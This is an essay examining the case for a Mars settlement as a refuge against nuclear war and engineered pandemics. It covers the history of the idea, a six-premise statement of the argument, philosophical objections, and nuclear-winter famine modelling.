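# The case for a Mars settlement as insurance against nuclear and biological catastrophe

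## Where the idea of Mars as insurance comes from

Some scientists, writers and rocket builders argue that people should settle Mars as insurance for the human species. They say humanity can now destroy itself with nuclear weapons or with pathogens that people have altered or designed, and that a settlement able to live without Earth would keep the species alive if everyone on Earth died. The best-known advocate today is Elon Musk, who founded the rocket company SpaceX in 2002 with the eventual goal of a city on Mars. The idea is much older than SpaceX, and its advocates have disagreed about which dangers it would insure against.

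### Extinction, collapse and refuge

People use "the end of the world" for disasters of very different sizes. Mass death is the smallest. The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed tens of millions of people, and the Second World War killed perhaps 3% of everyone then alive, yet farms, factories and governments kept working in most countries, and the world's population soon passed its old level. Collapse means that a civilization's institutions and industries stop working over a wide area for generations. The usual example is the western Roman Empire, where cities shrank and skills disappeared, but people kept living in the same places and their descendants built new states. Extinction is the death of every human being.

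A little over eight billion people are alive now. A war or plague that killed 99% of them would leave more than 80 million survivors, roughly the population of Germany, and one that killed 99.99% would leave about 800,000. Scattered survivors would have a chance to recover, though it is uncertain whether they could feed themselves, find one another and rebuild.

The case for Mars rests on extinction because, if people survived anywhere on Earth, they would continue the species without the settlement. Martians might still help them with knowledge or, much later, equipment, but humanity would depend on the settlement only if everyone on Earth died. The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the classic reason for caring so much about that case. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He held that the difference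 between the two wars is much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because killing the last 1% would also prevent all later generations from existing.

A refuge is any place, on Earth or off it, that people keep so that some of them survive a global catastrophe. An ordinary shelter protects whoever is inside until the danger passes, but a refuge must also hold enough people, with enough skills between them, to start again afterwards. Mars would be an unusual refuge because its residents could never live outside their habitats, even after the danger was over, and they might have no way to return to Earth.

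That is why advocates insist that the settlement be self-sufficient, meaning it could keep its people alive, replace its equipment and raise new generations without supplies from Earth. Nothing in space comes close today. Crews have lived aboard the International Space Station continuously since 2000 and recycle much of their water and air, but cargo ships bring their food and spare parts. A Martian town that grew all its own food but imported its computer chips would not be self-sufficient either. It would last longer without shipments, but only until its spare chips ran out.

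### From Clarke to the space colonies

The British science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke was linking spaceflight with human survival by the 1950s. He ended *Interplanetary Flight*, his 1950 introduction to rocketry, with a choice he credited to H. G. Wells: the universe or nothing. If people shrank from the challenge, he wrote, "the story of our race will be drawing to its close" (1960 edition, reprinted in Centauri Dreams, *A Thought for the Weekend*, 2017). Clarke was worried about stagnation, a longing for rest that ends in death, and the passage doesn't mention bombs or asteroids.

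Clarke had many readers. The Book of the Month Club bought *The Exploration of Space*, his next book on the subject. The astronomer Carl Sagan, who later made his own case for settling other worlds, called *Interplanetary Flight* a turning point in his scientific development, according to Centauri Dreams' *Clarke* (2013). As Gizmodo recounts, the essayist Philip Shockey went further than Clarke in 1959, arguing in "The Ultimate Necessity of Space Travel" that humans would never survive unless they left the planet.

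The insurance version and its familiar basket image seem to come later. Clarke said "We have too many eggs in one basket here on Earth", a line that organism.earth's *Arthur C. Clarke* dates to 1972. He added that once people have set up independent colonies, a disaster on one won't necessarily wipe out everybody. The colonies have to be independent because one that relies on shipments from Earth is also vulnerable to disasters there. The American novelist Robert Heinlein used the same image in a speech, calling Earth "too small and fragile a basket", one of many such lines in *Space Quotes to Ponder*.

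In the 1970s a movement formed around the idea, though its members had little interest in Mars. They followed the Princeton physicist Gerard O'Neill, who proposed huge rotating habitats in open space. In 1975 Carolyn and Keith Henson founded the L5 Society in Tucson, Arizona, to promote these habitats. L5 is a point on the Moon's orbit where a station would roughly hold its position. The Hensons' first worry was scarcity. *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report for the Club of Rome, had forecast that growth would run into the planet's limits, and the Hensons responded that people living in orbit could build satellites to beam solar power to Earth.

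Their other worry was nuclear war, and some of them came to support space weapons as a defence against it. The historian Peter Westwick traces this change in an essay discussed in The Space Review's *Forces of darkness and light*. In May 1976 Keith Henson pointed out, "with considerable reluctance", that solar-power satellites could also run lasers against missiles. Some members objected, fearing weapons in space. By 1979 Henson had dropped his doubts and was suggesting that the military could pay for the hardware that settlers needed, and in 1981 Carolyn Henson endorsed space lasers in an article called "Lase the nukes". In March 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a programme to stop ballistic missiles with weapons based in space, and prominent L5 members were among its advocates. Westwick finds no contemporary evidence that a council of space enthusiasts who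 had lobbied Reagan played a direct part in the decision, but he credits the wider movement with helping to prepare the ground for it.

Much of the movement's work on nuclear war therefore aimed to stop the missiles rather than to help people survive them. When its writers did imagine a few people escaping, the catastrophe could just as well be astronomical. *Colonies in Space* (Heppenheimer, 1977) begins with the Hollywood film *When Worlds Collide*, in which a spaceship carries a few people away before another planet hits Earth.

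In 1980, Louis Halle, a former State Department official, wrote in the *Foreign Affairs* article "A Hopeful Future for Mankind" that colonies in space would keep humanity safe if a global nuclear war broke out. Clarke and others had been connecting spaceflight with survival for decades, but Halle added a specific, man-made threat and wrote for foreign policy professionals, who already knew the threat was real. Two years later, in *The Fate of the Earth*, the journalist Jonathan Schell (1982) counted some fifty thousand warheads in the world, with a combined yield of about twenty billion tons of TNT, or 1.6 million times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

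### From asteroids to bombs and viruses

Asteroid impacts were still a standard example in the 1990s, after nuclear war had entered the argument. In *Sagan's rationale for human spaceflight*, Huang quotes a passage in which Sagan says that a cataclysmic impact on one world would probably leave the others untouched. Sagan worried about weapons too, but an impact easily illustrates the value of living on more than one world, because it doesn't depend on human malice or carelessness.

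Natural hazards, however, are a weak reason to settle Mars over any period that people can plan for. *Homo sapiens* has existed for roughly 300,000 years. If these hazards, including asteroids and supervolcanoes, had carried a 1% chance of extinction in each century, the chance of surviving all 3,000 centuries would have been 0.99 to the power of 3,000, or less than one in a trillion. The real risk must therefore be far below 1% a century. This reasoning calls for some caution because only a species that survived can do the calculation, but the long gaps between the impacts that left very large craters also suggest that the risk is low. Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute concluded that human activity accounts for the great bulk of the risk over the next few centuries, and most writers on the subject now agree. Astronomers can also look for dangerous asteroids years in advance,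 and engineers could try to deflect one given enough warning.

Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years, and genetic engineering for less. Going that long without a catastrophe is compatible with quite a high risk per century, so this record gives very little reassurance, unlike the much longer record that makes asteroid catastrophes look unlikely.

Stephen Hawking, the Cambridge physicist, probably did more than anyone to bring the new list of dangers to public attention. In a 2001 interview with the *Daily Telegraph*, he doubted that humanity would last another thousand years unless it spread into space. Of the threats he discussed, biology worried him most in the long term. He said that nuclear weapons need large facilities, whereas a small laboratory can do genetic engineering, and nobody can regulate every laboratory in the world. Someone might make a virus that destroys us, by accident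 or on purpose. He still called himself an optimist and expected people to reach the stars. In Hong Kong in 2006, he again named nuclear war and a genetically engineered virus among the disasters that could wipe out life on Earth.

Hawking's point about small laboratories changed the argument. During the Cold War, a handful of governments had the means of destruction, and one could at least imagine those governments agreeing to give them up. If the means spread to thousands of laboratories, prevention looks less dependable and a second home for the species looks more attractive to people who reason this way, though it would not necessarily be safe from a virus.

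William Burrows, who taught science writing at New York University, and Robert Shapiro, a chemist there, founded the Alliance to Rescue Civilization with others to keep a backup of human civilization away from Earth, with the Moon as the obvious first site. Shapiro made the case in "Back up civilization" in 2003, when the website Edge invited scientists to advise the American president. Burrows followed with a book, *The Survival Imperative*, in 2006.

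The term "backup", borrowed from computing, blurs the difference between preserving what people know, by storing libraries, seeds and DNA somewhere safe, and preserving the people themselves. A vault might be enough for the first, but preserving people is a far larger undertaking that requires families, farms and workshops.

### Musk's version

Musk has described a Mars settlement as both a backup and insurance. In 2018 he wanted a colony that would "back up the biosphere" against events such as nuclear war or a meteor strike, according to Distillations' *The Folly of the Martian Back-Up Plan* (2018). The essay countered that Earth would be easier to live on than Mars even after total nuclear war, an objection critics have raised ever since. By 2024 Musk was warning that the odds of a third world war were rising, and Fortune (2024) summarized his view of civilization as a tiny candle flickering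 in a vast darkness.

Elon Musk gave the fullest short statement of his motive on Joe Rogan's podcast in February 2025. Deccan Herald quotes him calling the project "a race against time" and asking whether Mars could become self-sufficient before Earth suffered a nuclear war or a meteor strike, or before civilization faded away "in adult diapers", by which he meant falling birth rates. He has also called a Mars colony "life insurance of life collectively". The comparison is fair in one respect, because a settlement would do nothing for the billions killed on Earth, and any benefit would go to those who come after.

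The three dangers he gave Rogan would act at different speeds, though. A nuclear war or an impact might conceivably kill everyone within a few years. Low birth rates would take many centuries to do so, and a Martian town whose residents had few children would face the same problem sooner because it would start with so few people.

In 2026 Musk turned SpaceX's attention to building a city on the Moon, which he thought the company could finish much faster than one on Mars, according to *Elon Musk's plans to colonize space launches this year* (Zimmerman, July 2026). He still planned to build on Mars afterwards. A lunar city could also be a refuge if it became self-sufficient, but it would be about three days' flight from Earth, while Mars is months away.

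Musk's latest account of the danger comes from an interview with Liel Leibovitz for *God Coded*, a podcast from the American magazine *Tablet*, whose first episode appeared on 1 December 2026. Giatti's *Were humans created in God's image?* reports that much of the conversation was about religion and the value of human consciousness. According to MTV Lebanon's *ماسك يُحذّر من سيناريوهات محتملة لاندثار البشرية!*, Musk said that civilization is at its highest point yet, at least in technology, and that a natural disaster, a nuclear world war or the development of artificial intelligence could threaten it. The threats reported there do not include engineered disease, Hawking's chief fear.

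The remedy Musk offered there was an archive. He wants stores of human knowledge on the Moon, on Mars and in deep space, and he warned that the destruction of modern civilization could set technology back by centuries (Миронов, 2026, *Маск призвал защитить достижения цивилизации от глобальных катастроф*, a report for the Russian news service Vesti). According to InfoVaticana's *«Hay buena probabilidad» de que hayamos sido creados a imagen de Dios* (2026), he also said that if this civilization falls but a nucleus remains, another will rise, and he acknowledged the influence of Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels. In those novels, a galactic empire falls, its people live on, and a colony of scholars at the edge of the galaxy works to shorten the dark age that follows.

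If civilization on Earth collapsed, an archive on Mars could save the survivors centuries of rediscovery, provided they could reach it or pick up its signal. If everyone on Earth died, the archive would be useful only to a self-sufficient settlement already on Mars.

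## Stating the argument as a chain of premises

Advocates usually make the case for Mars in a few sentences, without separating the steps. SpaceX did the same in the prospectus it filed in May 2026, ahead of its stock-market listing. Fortune (2026) quotes the company's view that living on one planet exposes humanity to existential threats, and City AM's *SpaceX IPO prospectus is notably vague on Musk's long-term ambitions* quotes the company's description of reliance on one planet as "a single point of failure". Engineers use that term for a part whose breakdown would stop the whole system, and they usually add a spare. Before paying for one, they would want to know how often the part breaks, whether the same fault would ruin the spare, when the spare would arrive and what else the money could buy. The same questions apply to a Mars settlement, along with a moral one.

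In full, the argument has six premises:

1. Nuclear weapons and biotechnology make human extinction far likelier than natural hazards do.
2. Most of this danger falls within a limited period.
3. A self-sufficient settlement on Mars would survive some of the catastrophes that kill everyone on Earth.
4. The settlement can be ready in time.
5. It would do more for its cost than the alternatives, such as preventing the catastrophe or building refuges on Earth.
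6. The survival of the species is reason enough to build it.

If all six premises are true, people ought to build the settlement soon. Someone could accept that a plague might kill everyone and still think that the settlement would come a century too late, or that governments would do more good by spending the money on detecting outbreaks. If a reader gives each premise an 80% chance of being true, regardless of whether the others are true, the chance that all six are true is only about 26%.

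Advocates rely on the claim that the danger will last only a limited period in two ways. It explains why a settlement is urgent, and it makes survival worth more, since people who came through a short dangerous period could look forward to a very long future. A permanent danger might seem to make a refuge more useful, but survivors on Mars would probably meet it again, a problem that the philosopher David Thorstad has examined closely.

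Philosophers often use a shorter form of the argument. Ian Stoner (2024), in *Against the Supposed Obligation to Prolong the Human Species*, gives what he calls the standard argument: people should act to make the species last as long as possible, and colonizing Mars is likely to do that. He notes that both sides have mostly argued about Mars and taken the duty to prolong the species for granted. The first five premises above break the claim about Mars into parts that people can check separately. The sixth is weaker than this duty, because someone can think that human survival is worth the price of a settlement without thinking that the species must last as long as possible at any cost.

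### Sagan's two powers

The best-known argument linking the danger to spaceflight comes from Sagan (1994), in *Pale Blue Dot*. He compared the dates of several inventions with the dates when people understood the harm they could do. Chemists invented CFCs, the gases once common in refrigerators, in the 1920s and 1930s, but nobody knew until 1974 that they attack the ozone layer. Nuclear weapons date from 1945, but scientists did not grasp the global consequences of a thermonuclear war until 1983. Given these delays, Sagan thought it likely that people had already created other, perhaps worse, dangers that were still unnoticed. If he was right, a general protection has an advantage over measures aimed at one known threat.

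Sagan then pointed out that humans became able to destroy themselves and to travel to other planets at almost the same time, through the same technology. Wernher von Braun, for example, built the first rocket capable of reaching the edge of space as a weapon for Nazi Germany. The two abilities emerged within a few centuries of each other on a planet 4.5 billion years old. Sagan estimated that someone dropped at random into Earth's history would have less than a 1 in 10 million chance of landing in this period.

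The shared technology explains why the two powers appeared together, but it gives no reason to expect that people will be able to live on Mars before they use their weapons. Sagan admitted this when discussing an argument by the Princeton astrophysicist J. Richard Gott III. Gott estimated how long humanity would last from its age alone, assuming that nobody should expect to be living at a special moment, such as the very beginning or end. He was 97.5% confident that humans would be gone within 8 million years, and equally confident that they would last at least another 12 years. Sagan found the reasoning "vaporish" and argued that our time is special because both powers are new, so the estimate should have a wider margin of error in both directions. He wrote that he did not know whether destructive technology would hasten extinction more than spaceflight would delay it.

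Sagan's phrase "time of perils" comes from the same chapter, where he imagined the histories of many inhabited planets. Some civilizations survive by limiting what their members may do, without leaving home, while others perish. In the next paragraph he introduced spaceflight for a different reason, arguing that every planet faces impacts from space sooner or later, so any civilization that lasts long enough must learn to leave. He widened the case only a few pages after that, when he wrote that self-sufficient communities on many worlds would protect the species from all kinds of catastrophes, including those nobody can foresee.

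Later Sagan considered whether people should give up dangerous technology altogether. He doubted that a simple farming society under strict control could last, because its rulers would abuse their power and others would be tempted to rebuild what they had lost. Hunting and gathering could feed a few tens of millions of people at most. He concluded that there was no way back from science, and that the technologies that threaten us and the means of escaping them are "racing neck and neck". Huang takes this as a race between kinds of technology, such as missiles against interplanetary launch vehicles, or biological weapons against life-support systems. But Sagan's sentence also covers means of escape that don't require leaving Earth. For example, the scientists who found the damage to the ozone layer made a worldwide ban on CFCs possible. Someone could therefore believe in the race and still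 put all the money into prevention.

Sagan also thought the insurance was cheap. He wrote that the spacefaring nations would not even have to double their space budgets to land people on nearby asteroids and set up bases on Mars, and that they knew how to do this in less than a human lifetime. But the protection he had described a page earlier came from self-sufficient communities, which are a much larger undertaking.

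### The danger period and the opportunity period

In December 2015 the magazine *GQ* published an interview in which Musk talked about Mars at length, as Fortune (2015) reported. He gave two reasons for going. One was the familiar backup: people back up their hard drives, he said, so perhaps they should back up life too, a remark that Futurism's *The Mind of Elon Musk* quotes. The other was that the chance to go might not last. According to TechRadar's *Musk fears World War 3 could ruin a mission to Mars*, he spoke of a window that could stay open "for a long time or a short time", in which people could establish a self-sustaining base before something pushed technology on Earth below the necessary level. (This has nothing to do with the launch windows that recur about every 26 months.)

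Musk asked whether a Mars base would become self-sustaining before spaceships from Earth stopped going. He thought a third world war might stop them, perhaps by way of a powerful movement against technology. He pointed out that in 1912 people were announcing a new age of peace. He also noted that the people who came after the pyramid builders and the Romans could no longer do what their predecessors had done.

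The war he described could end the flights and still leave billions of people alive. He was talking about the end of the opportunity period, the time when some society is both able and willing to settle another planet. The danger period is the time when humanity can destroy itself and has no population that would survive. If existing weapons can kill everyone, the danger period began sometime after 1945, but the opportunity to build a self-sufficient settlement is only now beginning, if it has begun.

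The period of danger and the period of opportunity can also end separately. The United States stopped sending people to the Moon without suffering any catastrophe, when President Nixon cancelled the last Apollo flights. After a world war, the survivors might lose their heavy rockets but keep some warheads, so the danger would outlast the opportunity. Governments might also bring weapons and dangerous laboratories under dependable control while spaceflight continued.

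People who confuse the periods are likely to make two mistakes. They may take Musk's remark that the chance to go could be short as evidence that extinction is near, although a society can lose interest in Mars, or the means to get there, without anyone dying. They may also assume that a serious danger makes it urgent to start building. If people will be able to reach Mars for the next three hundred years, they could spend the first fifty making Earth safer and still have time to settle. But an outpost will be stranded, however great the danger, if flights stop in twenty years and it needs them for thirty.

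A society that expects to lose the opportunity to settle Mars has a reason to act early, because it could not build the settlement later. Musk's remark supports acting early, provided the settlement is worth having and can be ready before the ships stop.

### Preventing extinction and shortening a dark age

Advocates claim two benefits. In the strong version of the argument, everyone on Earth dies and the species survives on Mars. In the weak version, civilization on Earth collapses, some people survive, and the settlers on Mars help them rebuild. Musk's hope that a nucleus of civilization could start another one after a collapse fits the weak version. Anders Sandberg, a philosopher then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, also gives the weak version in the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *The goodness of being multi-planetary*, where he remarks that if a disaster ended civilization on one world,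 there would still be somebody to send relief.

The weak version is attractive because a collapse is much easier to imagine than an extinction, and almost certainly more probable. But the moral weight that Parfit gave to the death of the last 1% doesn't apply to it, because in a collapse those people live. An advocate who quotes the chance of a collapse and then describes the loss of all future generations is combining the probability of one event with the stakes of another.

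The practical requirements also differ. To help Earth, the settlement would have to live without shipments throughout the dark age, perhaps for generations, and it would need a working radio link or ships that could make the return trip. Survivors might get as much help from seed stores, tools and libraries left on Earth, which they could reach on foot. In *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026), a study from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, Slava Turyshev insists that anyone comparing Mars with an alternative use the same outcome for both, and separate an interruption of the food supply from the irreversible loss of Earth's population. The six premises state the strong version of the argument.

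### Whether survival is reason enough

No estimate of risk can settle the last premise, because it is a moral claim. Philosophers have attacked it from several sides.

Stoner (2017) argues in *Humans Should Not Colonize Mars* that settlers would wrongly damage Mars as an object of scientific study. He proposes that scientists may use destructive methods on such an object only if those methods do not threaten what is valuable about it and no gentler method is adequate. One of his examples is Donald Currey, a graduate student studying past climates from tree rings in Nevada in 1964. Currey's borer jammed in an old bristlecone pine, and he cut down the tree to get the borer back. He counted 4,844 rings and realized that he had killed the oldest known organism on Earth.

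Settlers would continuously shed bacteria, yeasts and fungi. Experiments outside the International Space Station have shown that some lichens and fungal spores survive the vacuum and radiation of space. If organisms from Earth spread on Mars, scientists might never learn whether the planet had life of its own. Robots would do less harm, and crews in orbit around Mars could steer them without landing. Stoner adds a separate duty to disturb wilderness as little as possible. He expects that most people would blame cavers who smashed every crystal in a cave so remote that nobody else would ever see it.

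Stoner allows that weightier reasons can override both duties, just as a rescuer may land a helicopter in a protected wilderness to save stranded children. He argues that the survival of humanity does not override them here because a settlement would contribute little to it. Settlers would take war with them, and money spent on detecting and deflecting asteroids would protect people from an impact better than a settlement would. Even after an impact as large as the one that ended the age of the dinosaurs, Earth would still have breathable air and a magnetic field. Stoner is therefore disputing the claims about what a settlement would survive and what else the money could do. In the 2017 article he questions the duty to preserve the species only in passing.

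Joseph Gottlieb (2019), in *Space Colonization and Existential Risk*, replies with a thought experiment. Archaeologists find a new pyramid at Giza containing a vial that offers the best chance of curing cancer, but they can reach the vial only by destroying the pyramid. Gottlieb expects most readers to allow the destruction, and he argues that saving the whole species must count for more than curing a disease that does not threaten it. He then lowers the archaeologists' chance of getting the vial to 30%. He thinks most people would still go ahead, and he offers 30% as a conservative guess at a Mars colony's chance of success.

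The comparison omits the probability of the catastrophe. Cancer is killing people now, so a 30% chance of a cure is a 30% chance of helping people who are certain to need it. A settlement preserves the species only if it succeeds and a catastrophe then kills everyone on Earth. If the settlement had a 30% chance of succeeding and the catastrophe had, for illustration, a 1% chance of happening, the chance of both would be about three in a thousand. The stakes are also larger, and may justify the gamble, but readers' willingness to open the pyramid at 30% doesn't show that they would accept three in a thousand. Gottlieb accepts that extinction is not a present threat in the way cancer is, but replies that sensible people buy health insurance before they are dying.

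Gottlieb does not claim to have proved a duty to settle Mars. He says that proving one would require defending the duty to preserve humanity, which is awkward if people owe it to future generations, since choices made today affect which people will exist. It would also require comparing the costs and benefits of a settlement with those of measures such as cutting nuclear stockpiles, weighing the duty against others, and working out how much it demands of people alive now. Gottlieb shows that scientific conservation would be a poor reason to refuse a settlement that improved humanity's chances of survival, and for most of the article he assumes that a settlement would improve them.

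Sagan saw no objection to settling the rest of the solar system if it was lifeless, as it then appeared to be. If it was not, he wrote, the danger to other living things might partly offset the benefit of safeguarding our species. On that view, people should find out whether Mars has life before they settle it, and Stoner worries that settlers would make the question impossible to answer. Careful robotic exploration first would partly address both concerns but delay settlement.

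In a 2024 paper, Stoner directly attacks the value of survival. He tells the story of Bea, an explorer stranded on a distant planet, where her brain waves are slowly killing everything, including some gentle and intelligent creatures she has come to love. She lets herself die so that they can live. Stoner uses the story to show that a person can prefer the end of humanity in some place without being incoherent or hating people. He then argues that humans on Earth are in Bea's position, because they keep driving other species to extinction, and that they too should choose to end their line by having no more children.

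Many readers who agree about Bea will reject the comparison, since people have sometimes changed destructive habits, as they did with CFCs. Stoner's conclusion also doesn't make a nuclear war acceptable, because the war would kill people who want to live and a great many animals. But his argument does apply to the benefit a settlement offers, which would go only to later generations. Advocates therefore have to defend the value of those generations and can't rely on the horror of the deaths.

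*The Economist* objected to the motive in an editorial called "For life, not for an afterlife". It dismissed Musk's fear of extinction, arguing that diseases and wars never kill everyone, and called trying to hide from extinction "ignoble". It thought the best and brightest should share Earth's risks rather than have a way to escape them.

In his reply, Sandberg compared the settlers to Japanese villagers who move uphill, above the old stones that mark how far past tsunamis reached. The villagers do nothing shameful, though their neighbours may find them overcautious. Leaving is shameful only if it means abandoning others, and the first people on Mars would face more danger than those who stayed on Earth. He expected the settlement to attract risk-takers. Even if it became a haven for the rich like Monaco, he argued, everyone would gain equally from belonging to a species less likely to die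 out, and that gain could outweigh a good deal of inequality.

Sandberg has the stronger argument here. *The Economist* was judging the people who would leave, and their motives have little bearing on whether a settlement would work or is worth the money. Sandberg's claim that a second world would at least halve the total risk to humanity is less convincing, because it holds only if causes that would strike both worlds make up no more than half of the danger. He also concedes that it is unclear whether refuges in space are the best use of the money.

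### Four quantities to estimate

Turyshev offers a way to put numbers on the argument, using an example with four quantities. He states that their values are illustrations, not estimates of the risk of extinction or the reliability of a colony.

| Quantity | Meaning | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| p | the chance that a catastrophe kills everyone on Earth | 1% over 100 years |
| Readiness date | when the settlement becomes self-sufficient | after 30 years |
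| Conditional survival (q) | the chance that the settlement lives on, given that everyone on Earth has died | 0.9 |
| Effect of the best alternative (e) | the share of such extinctions that the best other use of the money would avert | 0.5 |

Each number corresponds to one of the premises. The size of p shows how seriously to take the claim about nuclear weapons and biotechnology, and the readiness date shows whether the settlement can be ready in time. The claim that a settlement would outlive Earth depends on q, and the comparison with prevention and refuges on Earth depends on e. Turyshev makes the value of survival a separate term because he treats it as a moral judgement that measurement cannot supply.

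The remaining premise, that the danger is temporary, has no separate number because it concerns how p is spread over time. Turyshev spreads the 1% evenly across the century, so his example does not assume this premise. If most of the danger fell in the next thirty years, the settlement would come too late to protect against most of it.

Gottlieb's 30% and Turyshev's 0.9 are compatible because they are estimates of different things. Gottlieb was guessing the chance that a colony would succeed at all. Turyshev's 0.9 applies only once the settlement is self-sufficient, and he warns that q could be low for one that still imports its medicines, fuel or electronic controllers.

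## Estimating the chance that nuclear war or engineered disease ends humanity

A catastrophe adds to p, the chance that everyone on Earth dies, only if it leaves no survivors. *Colonising Mars. For life, not for an afterlife* (The Economist, 2016) treats this as nearly settling the matter, because even a plague or war that killed billions would fall short of extinction, which "requires getting rid of everyone".

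Past epidemics support the objection that disease is unlikely to kill everyone. The 1918 influenza killed between 1% and 5% of the world's population. The diseases that Europeans carried to the Americas killed about 90% of the inhabitants, yet the survivors' descendants live there today. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a peer-reviewed survey of what could kill everyone, gives both figures and notes that disease contributed to only 3.7% of known species extinctions between 1500 and 2008.

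In his reply for the Oxford Uehiro Centre, Sandberg argued that human-made threats differ in kind from natural ones, because a wild virus has no purpose, while people regularly design weapons to do as much damage as possible and to get round defences. People also create dangers faster than nature does. A century ago there were no nuclear weapons, designer pathogens or gene drives (genetic changes built to spread through a wild population). He expected the list to keep growing.

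His point about intent matters more for disease than for nuclear war. Governments aim nuclear weapons at their enemies and hope to survive, so a nuclear war could kill everyone only through side effects that neither side wanted. Someone could release a pathogen, however, to kill as many people as possible. Very few people want that, though the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo came close. Its members tried to make a weapon from anthrax and attacked people with nerve gas in the 1990s. According to ÓhÉigeartaigh, they hoped to kill everybody except the cult's own few thousand followers.

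### From burning cities to famine

In the largest nuclear war that famine researchers have modelled recently, the explosions kill about 360 million people. Whether the death toll goes higher depends on a chain of later effects. The US National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) traces that chain.

The heat of a nuclear explosion can ignite material kilometres away, and the blast wave starts more fires in the wreckage, although it can also blow some out. Where there is enough to burn and the weather allows, separate fires can merge into a firestorm that sends up a strong column of hot air. The smoke contains black soot, and the harm it does depends largely on how high it rises. At lower altitudes, rain washes much of it out within days or weeks. In the stratosphere, the dry, stable layer that starts roughly 10 to 15 kilometres up, soot can remain for years.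 Sunlight warms the dark particles, which lifts them higher.

Soot from a nuclear war spreads around the world and absorbs sunlight. The land cools quickly, the oceans cool more slowly, and rainfall patterns change within about two weeks. Crops get less light and warmth, and many fields in the north become too cold for grain. Countries that usually export food keep it, so people can starve in places that had no part in the war. Sagan was one of the scientists who introduced this idea in the early 1980s under the name nuclear winter.

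ÓhÉigeartaigh takes his famine figures from a 2022 study by Lili Xia, a climate scientist at Rutgers University, and her colleagues. They used linked models of climate, crops and fisheries to estimate how many calories each country would have left after its stored food ran out, given six amounts of stratospheric soot from 5 to 150 million tonnes. A war between India and Pakistan could produce any of the five smaller amounts. The largest is for a modelled war between Russia and the United States and its allies, with attacks on China as well.

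| Soot (million tonnes) | War | Weapons on cities | Killed by the explosions | Without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | India and Pakistan | 100 | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 | India and Pakistan | 250 | 52 million | 926 million |
| 47 | India and Pakistan | 500 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 | United States, its allies and Russia | 4,400 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

Even in the smallest case, the world's crop calories fell by 7% over the first five years, a bigger drop than any since records began in 1961. In the largest case, crop production fell by about 90% in the third and fourth years. Fishing declined less, but wild sea fish supply only about 0.5% of the calories people eat.

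The last column depends heavily on the researchers' assumptions about human behaviour. They assumed that all international food trade stops, that people eat half of the grain now fed to animals, and that each country gives a minimum ration to as many people as it can support while the rest starve. If people instead ate all the grain now fed to animals, wasted nothing and shared food evenly across the world, there would be enough for everyone in the 47-million-tonne case. But the model leaves out radioactive contamination, ruined infrastructure and the breakdown of order in the countries at war, all of which would kill more people.

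The model used the 2010 population of 6.7 billion, so even after the largest war, a billion or more people still had food at the end of the second year.

### The argument about soot

Scientists broadly agree that a large amount of soot in the stratosphere would cool the planet, but they disagree about whether burning cities would put it there. In 2019 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, one of the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, modelled the fires from a regional war. They found that the fires produced less soot than earlier studies had estimated and lifted less of it high into the atmosphere, so the climate effects were milder.

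According to Ross's *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (2025), researchers at universities and civilian agencies mostly expect nuclear war to cause severe cooling, while those at the weapons laboratories mostly doubt it. Ross thinks the laboratories' interests have shaped their judgement. If a successful first strike would also starve the country that launched it, planning for one makes little sense, and some of the reason for new weapons disappears. Those interests are a good reason to check the laboratories' work closely, but they aren't evidence about how a modern city burns, and Ross accepts that the uncertainties are real.

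In 2021 the US Congress asked the National Academies to review the question, but left radioactive fallout out of its request. The Academies' committee published its findings in June 2025. It ran no models of its own and did not say which camp was right. It concluded that uncertainty enters at every step of the chain and accumulates, and that the gaps are especially wide in the study of fires and human behaviour. Records of past city fires may be a misleading guide because building materials and fire safety have changed, and nobody has mapped the fuel in modern cities well. The committee recommended that several teams run their models on the same scenarios and compare the results, as climate scientists do for global warming.

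The committee noted that earlier researchers had sometimes assumed countries would use their entire arsenals, whereas military strategy makes using about half of them more likely. It proposed assuming 2,000 warheads for a large war, while Xia and her colleagues assumed 4,400 in their worst case. Fewer warheads would probably mean less soot, though not in proportion, because the amount also depends on how many of them hit cities.

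Later research has found that nuclear war could damage the ozone layer, which shields the ground from harmful ultraviolet light, as well as cool the planet. Le Page (2026) reported in *A nuclear war between India and Pakistan could destroy the ozone layer* on modelling by Zhihong Zhuo of the University of Quebec in Montreal and her colleagues. They found that a war between India and Pakistan could damage the ozone layer as much as a larger one between the United States and Russia. Survivors and their crops would face stronger ultraviolet light just as the smoke cleared. A United Nations scientific panel is expected to publish its own assessment of nuclear war in 2027, the first such UN study since 1988.

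### Whether a nuclear winter could kill the last survivors

Most analysts who study extinction think some people would survive a nuclear war. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord explained in a 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, why he had not rated the danger higher in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. He knew of no scientific pathway from an all-out war with present arsenals to human extinction, and no solid account of how such a war could permanently end civilization. ÓhÉigeartaigh agrees that nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly, but thinks it would badly weaken humanity's ability to deal with other threats.

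Geography is the main reason a nuclear famine seems unlikely to end humanity. In the largest war Xia's team modeled, most countries could feed less than a quarter of their people, but Australia did much better. Wheat supplies almost half of Australians' calories once trade stops, and the varieties in the model coped with the cooler weather there. New Zealand also suffered less than most places. Xia's team expected refugees to strain supplies in both countries and warned that the national averages hide large differences between regions. But the famine would cause extinction only if it killed everyone in the south's farming towns, everyone in fishing communities and everyone living off stored food.

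Cascading failures make collapse more likely than climate models alone would indicate. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* warns that even a limited exchange could sharply raise food prices and knock out water and power systems far from any explosion. These failures would be deadly in large cities but less harmful to people who grow or catch their own food, who live on every inhabited continent.

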